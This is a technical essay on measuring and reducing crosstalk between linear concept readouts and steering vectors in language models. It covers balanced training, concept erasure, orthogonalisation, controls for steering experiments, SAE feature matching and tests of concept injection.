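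| Surgeon or nurse, gender (biographies) | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, negation (Amazon reviews) | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion, first person (Amazon reviews) | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Among equally accurate occupation readouts in Qwen, some respond more than four times as strongly to gender as others. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Most of the results are far above that range, but the negation results are not. The restaurant figures are based on the fewest readouts, because only nine in Qwen and eight in Gemma met the standard for equivalence there.

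Choosing the more accurate readout doesn't reliably reduce the crosstalk. Across readouts within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between accuracy and the size of the shift ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma, where more accurate readouts tended to have less crosstalk, to +0.38 for biographies in the same model, where they tended to have more. Testing a readout on edits to its target concept doesn't show whether it has low crosstalk either. Every nearly-best service readout responded to a changed opinion of the service by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as it should, but the responses to a changed opinion of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the training conditions.

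The two Amazon settings separate the effect of the training sample from that of natural usage. They show that a neighbour with no natural link to the target can contaminate a readout at least as badly as one with a strong link. Negations occur in 64% of negative and 30% of positive reviews, whereas the writers refer to themselves about equally often in both. When Klein resampled the reviews so that each neighbour agreed with the target 90% of the time, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The negation figure is probably too low, because the edits also change the strength of the opinion in the opposite direction. Compared with training on independent data, the shifts were larger by 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

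The reliability of these numbers depends on the edits. People wrote the restaurant edits and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then judged each pair of texts in random order, without being told which text was edited or what should have changed. For restaurant reviews and biographies, Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the neighbour had changed and the target had not, with no loss of fluency and no other major change in meaning. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used word lists to check the neighbour instead, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong.

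Klein tested this filter on restaurant reviews and found that 94% of the accepted pairs were correct according to human labels, compared with 83% of all judged pairs. The filter also rejected half of the correct pairs. When Klein planted errors in edits that had already passed, the filter accepted at most 8% of reversed opinions but up to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion. Two other language models later checked 100 accepted Amazon edits, and each rated between 12% and 22% of the negation edits as wrong.

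The restaurant shifts were smaller after filtering. In Qwen, the shifts for nearly-best readouts ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 with all 210 edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 with the 86 accepted ones. The ranking of the readouts hardly changed, so the comparison between readouts is more reliable than any single figure. The placebo edits to restaurant reviews were also smaller than the human rewrites, so they are a lenient baseline.

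Klein lists further limits. Each setting tests one named neighbour, so a readout that passes may still respond to others. The two judges often disagreed, and the pairs that both accepted may be unusual. The study covers only linear readouts in two models of similar size. Resampling created the training correlations, although for the biographies these were close to the natural rates. The tests show only what a score tracks in the text, not what the model does with either concept.

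### Balanced training data

The most direct fix is to train on texts where the target and neighbour concepts occur independently. Suppose the two concepts add perpendicular vectors a and b of equal length, and are either both present or both absent in 90% of the texts. The difference in means is then a + 0.8b, as in the earlier calculation of measured cosines, so its crosstalk is 0.8. In simulated activations with the same 90% agreement, Klein measured crosstalk of about 0.75 for every family of readout that used no neighbour labels. With 50% agreement, both the formula and the simulation give about 0.

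In the language models, balanced training brought the average shift to within 0.08 of zero for nearly-best readouts in the biographies and both Amazon settings. In the restaurant reviews, an average shift of between 0.02 and 0.28 remained in Qwen. These averages understate how much individual reviews moved, typically 0.25, because upward and downward shifts partly cancelled.

The restaurant result arises because the food and service directions overlap. Among reviews with the same opinion of the service, the food direction has a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 with the service direction. Taking a difference in means from balanced data removes the overlap that comes from the texts but not the overlap that comes from the activations. Klein used the geometry of the directions to predict the food sensitivity of these readouts, with an average error of 0.11.

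Trained readouts do better, but we shouldn't expect them to remove all of the overlap. Consider the readout Σ⁻¹Δ from the discussion of unequal noise. If the neighbour is present in half of the texts in each class, it adds a variance of 0.25 along v to the noise variance σ². The readout then has a crosstalk of

cσ² / (σ² + 0.25·(1 − c²)).

For σ = 0.3, this is 0.22 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.59 at 0.9. The readout that best detects happiness still has some crosstalk from interest, because the noise added by removing the rest would outweigh the benefit. When the noise is large, the crosstalk stays close to c. Klein saw the same pattern. Logistic regression kept most of the overlap in noisy simulated data, but much less in the restaurant reviews, where the service opinion is easy to decode.

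Readouts can score lower on balanced data because the neighbouring concept no longer helps them. In the restaurant reviews, the best AUROC in Qwen was 0.966 when the food and service opinions agreed in 90% of texts, and 0.924 when they agreed no more often than chance. The test data had the same agreement as the training data in each case, so the food opinion contributed to the 0.966. The 0.924 is the fairer estimate of how well the readouts detect the service opinion itself. The difficulty with balanced training is finding or writing enough reviews that praise the food but criticise the service, and enough that do the reverse.

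### Training the target against the neighbour

If every text to be scored contains exactly one of the two concepts, a researcher can train the readout on target-only texts against neighbour-only texts. The difference in means is then u − v. Using this direction raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.85 for telling happiness from interest at a cosine of 0.9.

This readout does poorly on other tasks. A unit of interest lowers its score by as much as a unit of happiness raises it, so its crosstalk is −1. When it is used to detect happiness in texts without interest, its AUROC is Φ(√(1 − c)/(2σ)). This is 0.88 at a cosine of c = 0.5 and 0.70 at c = 0.9, compared with 0.99 for a plain projection.

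Researchers often compromise by adding neighbour-only texts to the ordinary negative examples. This can overcorrect if they don't also add texts with both concepts to the positive examples. If half of the negative texts contain interest and none of the positive ones do, the difference in means is u − 0.5v. When the two directions are perpendicular, there was no crosstalk to correct, but the new readout has a crosstalk of −0.5. When their cosine is 0.5, the subtraction happens to cancel the overlap exactly, and at 0.9 a crosstalk of 0.73 remains. Including interest equally often in the happy texts turns the method into balanced training, so the result no longer depends on a lucky cancellation.

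### Erasing the neighbour's direction

Another repair removes the neighbour's direction, v, from every activation and trains the readout on what is left. This also removes the part of u that lies along v, leaving a fraction 1 − c² of u's squared length, or 19% at a cosine of 0.9. Restoring the target to full strength then multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − c²), as unmixing does. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that no linear map can avoid this amplification. Any map that leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero must stretch some vector by at least 1/√(1 − c²), and no such map exists at a cosine of 1 or −1.

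In an extreme case, 30 small networks compress 16 features into 4 dimensions, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction lowered the AUROC for B from 0.85 to 0.50 and more than doubled the error in reconstructing A.

In other cases, erasure removes very little of the vector. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a steering vector that produced analogies but, at high strength, made models repeat the word "Imagine". The paper removed the output directions of that word and a few others from the vector, which shortened it by only 1% to 5%. A 5% reduction in length means that the removed part had a cosine of about 0.31 with the original vector. The cleaned vector still produced analogies, without the repetition.

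The choice of direction to erase matters more than the method of erasing it. In the example with perpendicular vectors and 90% agreement, the neighbour's overall difference in means is 0.8a + b, which includes a large component along the target direction a. Erasing it leaves only the direction a − 0.8b in the plane of a and b. A readout along that direction has a crosstalk of −0.8, while projecting onto a has none.

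An ordinary check, which compares average scores for texts with and without the neighbour, would miss this. Of the texts with the neighbour, 90% have the target, so their average score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Of those without it, 10% have the target, so their average is also 0.1. The score's relationship to the neighbour appears only when one holds the target fixed.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose a score doesn't depend on the neighbour once the target is fixed, and averages m₁ on texts with the target and m₀ on texts without it. Texts with the neighbour then score β·(m₁ − m₀) higher on average than texts without it, where β is the association defined earlier. This difference is zero only if β is zero or m₁ equals m₀, which would mean the score doesn't respond to the target on average. When the concepts are correlated, a researcher must therefore choose between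 removing the score's overall association with the neighbour and removing the crosstalk, and for a concept readout the crosstalk is the one to remove.

The remedy is to estimate the neighbour's direction separately within each target class, as when measuring cosines between correlated concepts, and erase both estimates. In the example, both equal b. He and colleagues do this with a variant of LEACE, a standard erasure method that equalises the averages of two groups while changing the data as little as possible. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. After ordinary LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable in all four models among images with the same target label. On chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, their variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis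 was about as low as with LEACE.

Klein's other 35 readouts apply the same idea to language models. They are logistic regressions fitted after removing the neighbour's average difference within each target class. The table compares them with ordinary logistic regression at 90% agreement. The layer and regularisation for each were chosen on development data.

| Setting | Shift before and after erasure, Qwen | Shift before and after erasure, Gemma |
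|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.83 to 0.34 | 0.63 to 0.14 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 to 0.07 | 0.24 to 0.07 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04 to 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17 to 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.04 |

The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in all eight cases. In the toxicity data, erasure lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05, and in Qwen it reduced the shift only from 0.40 to 0.28. Part of the AUROC loss comes from removing the shortcut, because the shortcut helps on test data with the same correlation.

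The remaining shifts are probably partly due to the small number of disagreeing texts. A training sample of 2,000 Amazon reviews with 90% agreement has about 100 reviews of each disagreeing kind, so the estimate of the neighbour's direction within each class is noisy. Without erasure, a researcher can still reduce the shift by choosing the readout with the best AUROC on disagreeing development texts. Averaged over three training samples, this lowered the food shift in Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54, while AUROC fell by 0.012. When the candidates included erased readouts, the same rule always selected one of them, and the shift fell to 0.34.

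More elaborate erasers are unlikely to help a readout that is trained afterwards. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that two linear erasers that remove the same directions give identical predictions after a linear model is refitted without regularisation, because the refitted model can compensate for whatever else the erasers do. Their eraser, SPLICE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the target, which matters when refitting is impossible or uses regularisation. But it removes the neighbour's overall difference, so a refitted readout in the example above would still have a crosstalk of −0.8.

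Some erasure methods keep removing directions until no linear classifier can detect the neighbouring concept. *SwordBench* (2026) avoids these methods because each round may also damage other concepts that correlate with the neighbour. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) goes further and removes traces that only nonlinear classifiers can use, which is useful for privacy. But a concept readout is a weighted sum, so making the averages equal within each target class already removes its average crosstalk, and erasing more loses signal for little benefit.

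### Making directions perpendicular afterwards

With many concepts, a researcher may prefer to adjust all the directions at once. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* does this for concept activation vectors in image networks. It defines a concept's orthogonality as one minus its average absolute cosine with the other concepts, so 1 means perpendicular to all of them. The training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss:

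loss = fit to the concept labels + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors. When each has length 1, CCᵀ contains their pairwise cosine similarities, and it equals the identity matrix I if they are all perpendicular. The weight α is unrelated to Klein's α. A variant multiplies the penalty for chosen pairs to prioritise the strongest overlaps.

The study used 40 facial attributes from the CelebA photographs, and synthetic birds in which a given beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, and the average AUROC was usually slightly lower than at the start. Among the facial attributes, the AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and barely changed for "black hair". For these attributes in one network, weights between 0.0001 and 1 gave both high orthogonality and a high AUROC, while much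 larger weights made the AUROC collapse.

The adjusted vectors also worked better for editing. In a generative model of faces, adding the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses, but adding the adjusted one mostly didn't. In a second experiment, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box that often appeared with the timestamp. The classifier came to rely on the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector helped only slightly and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. Removing the adjusted vector gave good accuracy with and without timestamps.

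These results support the method for editing, but they are weak evidence that it removes crosstalk from a readout. Crosstalk is the product of one concept's readout vector with another concept's representation vector, which the penalty does not measure. Suppose the true directions for happiness and interest in the toy model have a cosine of 0.6, and we rotate both away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular. The happiness vector becomes (0.95, −0.32), which scores 0.95 for happiness and 0.32 for interest, so the crosstalk is one third of the happiness score. If the true directions had a cosine of 0.9, this ratio would be 0.63. Removing the crosstalk completely would require the two readout vectors to have a cosine of −c, where c is the cosine between the true directions, and the penalty would count that as overlap.

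Adjusting one vector at a time has a different drawback. If we subtract from the happiness vector its component along the interest vector, the happiness readout no longer responds to interest, but the interest readout still responds to happiness with the full 0.6. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a similar subtraction, removing the vector trained on false positives from the original one. Visualisations of the "car" vector then showed much less road and vegetation. The researchers caution that this approach assumes subtraction works better than training with more hard negatives, and they didn't compare the two.

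The AUROC doesn't show whether the adjusted vectors are better readouts. The drop for "young" may mean that its vector lost part of the concept, or only that it no longer picks up correlated attributes such as grey hair. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the AUROC for "young" among faces with the same hair colour.

### When the overlap belongs to the target

Every repair that removes a neighbour depends on the target remaining the same concept without it. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy, so erasing empathy leaves 11% of warmth's squared length. The remainder may be a clean measure of warmth, or it may measure only the unusual features of warm characters who lack empathy.

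The more neighbouring concepts we make a readout ignore, the less it responds to what they all share. In the earlier example, happiness adds p + h and every other emotion adds p plus a vector of its own, where p marks emotional text in general. A plain projection, scaled to give 1 for a happy text, gives 0.5 for a text that contains only p. If we make the readout ignore one other emotion, with as little noise as possible, that score falls to a third. With eight others, it falls to a tenth. The readout still gives 1 for happy texts, but it increasingly measures what distinguishes happiness from other emotions rather than emotional tone in general. We want this for the eclipse conversation, but it would be a mistake to use such a readout to decide whether a conversation is emotional at all.

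One way to check whether a neighbour can be separated from the target is to try writing texts that contain the target without the neighbour. If readers accept these texts as clear examples of the target, the neighbour is separable and removing it is reasonable. If they don't, the neighbour is probably part of what the target means. In Klein's toxicity data, judges rejected most edits that swapped one group for another, mainly because the swap changed a claim about the group and not just its name. A toxicity readout that ignored which group a comment was about might therefore miss part of what makes the comment toxic.

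When a repaired readout passes the check, this can also show that the fault was in the original readout rather than in the model. Klein tested every readout on the same restaurant reviews, in which the opinions of the food and the service disagreed, and never changed the models. In Qwen, nearly-best readouts had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.69 on those reviews after correlated training and 0.84 to 0.90 after balanced training. The activations therefore already distinguished the opinion of the service from that of the food, and the limit was in the readouts. A failed repair would be much weaker evidence about the model, because there may have been too few training texts, the layer may have been a poor choice, or the difference may be one that no weighted sum can read.

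## Steering one concept and measuring another

The restaurant reviews show that a model's activations can distinguish two opinions, but they don't show whether the model uses the difference. Steering concept A and measuring concept B can test this, but part of the result follows from arithmetic and would be the same in any model.

### Arithmetic and evidence

Let a and b be the unit directions for concepts A and B at one layer, with cosine similarity c. Adding α·a to the activation changes its projection onto b at that layer by αc, whatever the model computes, so measuring this change gives no information beyond the cosine.

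Measuring B at a later layer is better, but part of the rise in B's readout still comes directly from the added vector, because α·a stays in the residual stream. Suppose we add A's direction at layer 12 with α = 5, and its cosine with B's direction at layer 20 is 0.4. B's readout at layer 20 would rise by 5 × 0.4 = 2 even if the layers in between did not respond to the change. If it rises by 3.5, those layers contributed 1.5, and only this part is evidence about the model. This subtraction requires the cosine between A's direction at layer 12 and B's at layer 20, even though a cosine across layers is a poor measure of similarity.

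The model's answers and the text it writes are the best measurements, because they depend on everything the model does after the steering. But whoever rates the text can introduce crosstalk. A judge who finds happier text more interesting will report a cross-effect that the steering didn't cause. Behaviour can also reveal effects that readouts miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as translation. In five cases, steering worked even though none of the decoders could find the task in the activations.

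### What the cosine predicts

Let Y be a behavioural measure of B, such as a rating of how interested the model's text sounds. If Y responds linearly to changes in the activation, there is a vector g such that adding any vector d changes Y by g·d. Steering with α·b then changes Y by E = α·g·b. To find the effect of steering with α·a, we split a into a part along b and a remainder, a = c·b + √(1 − c²)·r, where r has length 1 and is perpendicular to b. The change in Y is

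α·g·a = c·E + √(1 − c²)·α·g·r.

If the part of A orthogonal to B has no effect on Y, steering A changes Y by c times as much as steering B does, where c is the cosine between A and B. For example, if the cosine is 0.6 and steering B changes Y by 10 points, we would expect steering A to change it by 6.

This prediction assumes a linear response, added vectors of equal length, and steering at the same layer. If the lengths differ, we multiply the prediction by the length of A's vector divided by the length of B's. It also assumes that g·r is zero, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In effect, the rest of the model uses g to read out B, and a readout vector need not point along its concept's direction. The table gives the change in Y for three possible versions of g. In all three, the cosine between the directions for A and B is 0.6, and steering B raises Y by 10 points. In the first,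 g points along b. In the second, g is the unmixing readout, which ignores A. In the third, the remainder of A raises Y by a further 5 points per unit, as it might if the model had learned that happy people tend to be interested in things.

| Added vector | Responds only along b | Ignores A | A also promotes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| a with its b component removed | 0 | −6 | 4 |
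| 0.6·b plus 0.8 times a random direction | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| random direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same cosine between two concept directions, steering one concept could change the measure of the other by 0, 6 or 10 points. Overlap alone could explain a change of 6 points, while a change near 0 would be good evidence that later layers separate the two concepts, provided that steering B works.

Measured cross-effects don't follow the cosine closely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tried to predict each behaviour's cross-effects with a rule fitted to the other behaviours. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, didn't indicate a small effect on refusals either. The paper argues that no similarity measure can predict cross-effects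 well, because steering A may change B far more than steering B changes A, while the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. This objection doesn't apply to the prediction c·E, which can differ between the two cases because it also depends on how easily the measured concept responds to steering.

In *PERSONA* (2026), the personality vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a similarity of 0.601, but steering with "nervous" changed the carelessness score only 18% as much as the nervousness score. *PERSONA* concludes that steering stays well targeted despite the overlap. However, the overlap predicts that steering with "nervous" will change carelessness 60% as much as steering with "careless" would, and the experiment steered only with "nervous". If carelessness responds to its own vector as strongly as nervousness does, the effect on carelessness is less than a third of the prediction.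 If carelessness is hard to change by any means, 18% may be all that the overlap could produce.

### Controls

**Random directions.** Any large enough vector disturbs a model, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak control. A LessWrong post, *finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, compared random directions with difference-in-means directions for language, programming language and gender in three models. The models responded much more strongly to the difference-in-means directions. An effect larger than the random one may therefore show only that A's vector is a real concept direction. Directions for several unrelated concepts are a stricter control. The table's mixture of b and a random direction is also stricter, because it has the same overlap with B as A does. If A changes B's outcome no more than this mixture does, overlap is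 enough to explain the effect. This comparison works even if the response to B isn't linear.

Steering with **A with its B component removed**, a − c·b, measures the effect of the part of A that doesn't overlap with B. We shouldn't rescale this vector to a's length, because its effect and the effect of the overlap, c·b, would then no longer add up to the full effect of a. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used this control on directions that change a model's risk-taking and directions that change how the model describes its risk-taking. After the self-report directions were removed, two sets of behavioural directions kept 97% and 92% of their effects on behaviour, so overlap with self-report explains little of those effects.

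When a direction has several neighbours, removing them one at a time isn't enough to show that its effect is separate from theirs. In the same study, two sets of self-report directions kept 72% and 76% of their effects, on average, after one other self-report set was removed. The paper notes that these effects may still depend on the combined span of the other sets. For example, if a = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing either neighbour leaves half of a's squared length, but removing both leaves nothing.

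Removal can also weaken the steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making all the personality directions perpendicular substantially reduced steering strength. A researcher should therefore check that the reduced vector still changes A. The result also depends on having the right b. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) made the directions for warmth and sycophancy perpendicular, but its training data contained almost no warm texts without sycophancy. With such data, removing the sycophancy direction may also remove some warmth.

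We need to steer B as a positive control, because without its effect, E, we have no prediction to compare the cross-effect with. We can't infer E from how well the activations separate texts with and without B. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering success across 50 behaviours. Other measures predict success better. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how accessible a concept is in the model's output space, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. This measure could help in choosing a layer, but the paper tested steering on the probability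 of a single target word, and longer text may behave differently.

The positive control should use the same prompts as the cross-concept test, because the prompt can affect whether steering works. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in the prompt easily overrode its steering. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on two models and found that side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and were sometimes severe.

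Steering with both signs helps separate the effect of A's direction from changes that occur with either sign. If the response is linear, adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects. Suppose adding it raises the interest rating by 2 points and subtracting it lowers the rating by 8. The direction's effect is half the difference between these changes, or 5 points. Half their sum, −3 points, is the loss common to both, perhaps because steering makes the text worse. If we had only added the direction, we would have reported an effect of 2 points. Results for individual prompts are also worth reporting, since a vector that works on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on some of them.

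### Logical validity and plausibility

People tend to judge an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested whether overlapping directions could explain this. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 classical types, half with true conclusions such as "Some dogs are canines" and half with false ones such as "Some dogs are cats". Ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families judged whether each argument was valid. In a separate task, they judged whether the conclusions alone were true.

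| Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly | Correct when conclusion is plausible | Correct when conclusion is implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid arguments | 68% | 98% |

The study measures confusion by the content effect, which is the average accuracy gained when plausibility points to the right answer. In the table, it is the average of 39 and 31 percentage points, or 0.348. The content effect fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

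At each layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for validity and plausibility from activations just before the answer, grouping the examples by the model's own answers. They then steered against each answer, adding the direction if the model had said "invalid" and subtracting it if it had said "valid", and counted how many answers flipped. Almost none flipped in early layers, but nearly all did in late layers. They therefore averaged the cosine between the two directions only over layers where each direction flipped more than 75% of answers in its own task. This average was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. They also compared validity with two control concepts, harmlessness and being the broader of two categories. The cosines were 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. The Gemma models had a mixture of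 high and low cosines in early layers, but steering didn't work there.

Steering with the plausibility direction also flipped validity judgements, and steering with the validity direction flipped plausibility judgements. In nine of the ten models, the flip rate was above 75% in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the highest rate was about 50%. These rates measure changes in the model's answers, so the effect is not just the arithmetic result of adding one direction and measuring along the other at the same layer.

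However, overlap alone would produce roughly this result. Adding the full difference in means moves the average "invalid" activation to the average "valid" one. If the boundary between the two answers lies halfway, a vector of the same length that has a cosine of 0.6 with that difference moves the activation 60% of the way and flips the answer. A flip rate near 100% therefore doesn't show that the plausibility direction affects validity as strongly as the validity direction does. Measuring the change in the log-odds of the answer would allow a comparison with c·E. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the cosines of the control concepts but not their steering effects, and they added the vectors at their original lengths.

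The shared component may also represent the model's answer more than the concepts, because "valid" and "true" are both ways of approving a statement. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a subspace in three models that could steer wrong judgements about arithmetic towards correct ones. A probe on that subspace predicted the model's answer perfectly, but predicted whether the arithmetic was correct no better than chance. The same could well be true of validity and plausibility, because the activations were grouped by the model's answers. The harmlessness control helps somewhat, but another judgement of approval, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, would be a better control.

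Alignment, measured by cosine, modestly predicted the size of the content effect. Three wordings of each prompt style in ten models gave 57 usable combinations. In a regression that allowed for prompt style and differences between models, each 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with a 0.056 increase in the content effect (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10, p = 0.017). Answering directly instead of reasoning first raised the content effect by 0.188, as much as a 0.34 increase in cosine would predict. But the cosines did not differ significantly between the two prompt styles (p = 0.625). Alignment may therefore help explain why some models are more biased than others, but it can't explain why reasoning first removes most of the bias.

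Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by steering. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 with accuracy almost unchanged. The vector they added was the average activation in the validity task minus the average in the plausibility task, so it also reflects every difference between the two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the overlap between the two concept directions caused the bias, although they regard the result as further support for their account.

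### Clean readouts and independent control

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both reading and steering across the same set of concepts. They generated sentences from a grammar that sets voice, tense, sentiment and domain independently, with 11 values in total, such as "past" or "science". In the small models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they trained a probe for each value on middle-layer activations and tested it on the labels for all the others. The accuracies look ideal, with each probe nearly perfect on its own value and at chance on other concepts. Each probe was below chance on other values of its own concept, because a sentence in the past tense can't also be in the present.

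An accuracy matrix can look like this even when probes have considerable crosstalk. Suppose a probe's score is T + 0.6N, where T and N are 1 if the target and neighbour concepts are present and 0 if not. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe's classifications depend only on T, so if T and N are independent, its accuracy on N is exactly 50%. But among texts with the same T, its AUROC for N would be 1. The matrices therefore show that each probe's decisions follow its own concept, but not that its scores are unaffected by the others.

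Mueller and colleagues steered with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a strength and a direction. Most features responded to only one concept. The researchers chose the feature that best tracked each value, set its strength to five times its maximum in the training data, and used final-layer probes to measure the change in all the values. The target usually rose, but many unrelated concepts changed too.

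Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on values of other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation between two of the concepts in its training data. Because the sum covers seven to nine other values, a score of 0.25 means the effect on the target was about twice the average side effect. At 0.84 it was about seven times, which is still far from independent control.

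Clean readouts did not imply independent control, at least for SAE features. The study didn't steer with the probes' own directions. The mismatch is less surprising because an SAE feature has separate readout and representation vectors, so the readout vector can be completely insensitive to interest while the representation vector overlaps with it. Choosing features by their influence on the final probes, rather than by how well they tracked the labels, produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

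Mueller and colleagues steered two features together to test whether side effects could also come from interactions between features. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so two features can act without interacting and still each change several concepts. The researchers trained one type of autoencoder, the sparse shift autoencoder, on the final layer, where they also applied the probes. If they steered it at that layer too, its additivity and side effects both follow from the vectors alone.

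### Matching steering vectors to SAE features

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) tested whether a successful steering vector contains the concept it is named after. If it does, breaking the vector down into SAE features should recover the feature for that concept. The study covered 950 concepts from AXBENCH and a security-related collection, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests.

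A small sample doesn't explain this null result. If the SAE has 16,384 features, a common size for this model, and each test covered all 950 concepts, chance alone would put the right feature in the top 20 for about one concept. Six successes would have been significant after correction, so even a 1% recovery rate, or about ten concepts, would have been significant.

Baselines other than chance are also relevant. Some vectors seemed to align with SAE features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax, which could appear in the top 20 for any concept. Shukla therefore proposes Structural Specificity Testing, which requires vectors to recover concept-specific features beyond calibrated null baselines. One such baseline could pair each steering vector with the feature for a different concept. If the happiness vector recovers the feature for interest as often as the one for happiness,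 the recovery isn't specific to happiness.

The problem may be the SAE features themselves. AXBENCH defines a concept by an automatically generated label for one SAE feature, and the label may be wrong or describe only part of what the feature does (*Retrieval is Enough*, 2026). In that paper's test with ten concepts, steering with the labelled features almost never produced text that was both coherent and about the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the AXBENCH steering scores of SAE features by keeping only features with a strong effect on the output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore point to the wrong feature for steering. Mueller and colleagues found that SAEs usually spread a concept over several features, and that a probe improved little after the first ten or so.

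Breaking a steering vector down into SAE features is another weak point, because SAEs are trained on whole activations, while a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. If happiness weakens some features, the difference contains negative amounts of them, which an ordinary SAE can't represent. A positive control would be to take the difference in mean activations between texts that do and don't activate a given feature, then check whether the procedure recovers that feature. Without such a control, a recovery rate near zero is weak evidence that steering vectors don't encode concepts.

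Shukla's other main finding is that vectors trained by gradient descent to change behaviour had the largest effects, yet were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that behaviour doesn't determine a steering vector, because many different vectors have the same effect. In its experiments, vectors kept 95% to 100% of their steering effect after perpendicular changes. If we add a vector that has no effect on behaviour, is as long as a, and is perpendicular to both a and b, the sum steers as a did, but its cosine with b is 0.42 instead of 0.6. The cosine between two vectors trained only for their behavioural effects is therefore a poor basis for predicting cross-effects. Differences in means are safer, because the texts determine them.

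### Identifying an injected concept

Another way to measure discrimination is to inject one of several concepts and ask the model which it was. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with nine concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked for the concept's number in a shuffled list. They read the probabilities of the numbers at layer 62 of 64 because the signal weakened in the last layers.

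With the best of 24 prompts, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. With the prompts that described the injection correctly, they carried from 0.61 bits without background information to 1.05 bits with a document arguing that models can introspect. The researchers note that random noise couldn't produce such results. They also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that the results show the injected concept persists, not that the model recognises it.

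Information in bits doesn't measure whether the answers are correct or how similar the confused concepts are. A model that always swapped "love" and "fear" but got every other answer right would score the full 3.17 bits. A model that confused "cats" with "bread" half the time would lose as much information as one that confused "cats" with "truth" half the time, although only the first would look like trouble telling similar concepts apart.

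Comparing how often the model confuses each pair of concepts with the cosine between their directions can help explain the confusions. If the model named the concept with the larger projection, and the noise were 0.3 in every direction as in the earlier examples, it would confuse two concepts 1% of the time at a cosine of 0, 5% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.9. Confusions caused by overlap should therefore become more common as the cosine rises, and each concept should be mistaken for the other. A model biased towards certain answers would instead give one of them, such as "programming", after many injections, including those of directions that have a low cosine with the one for "programming".

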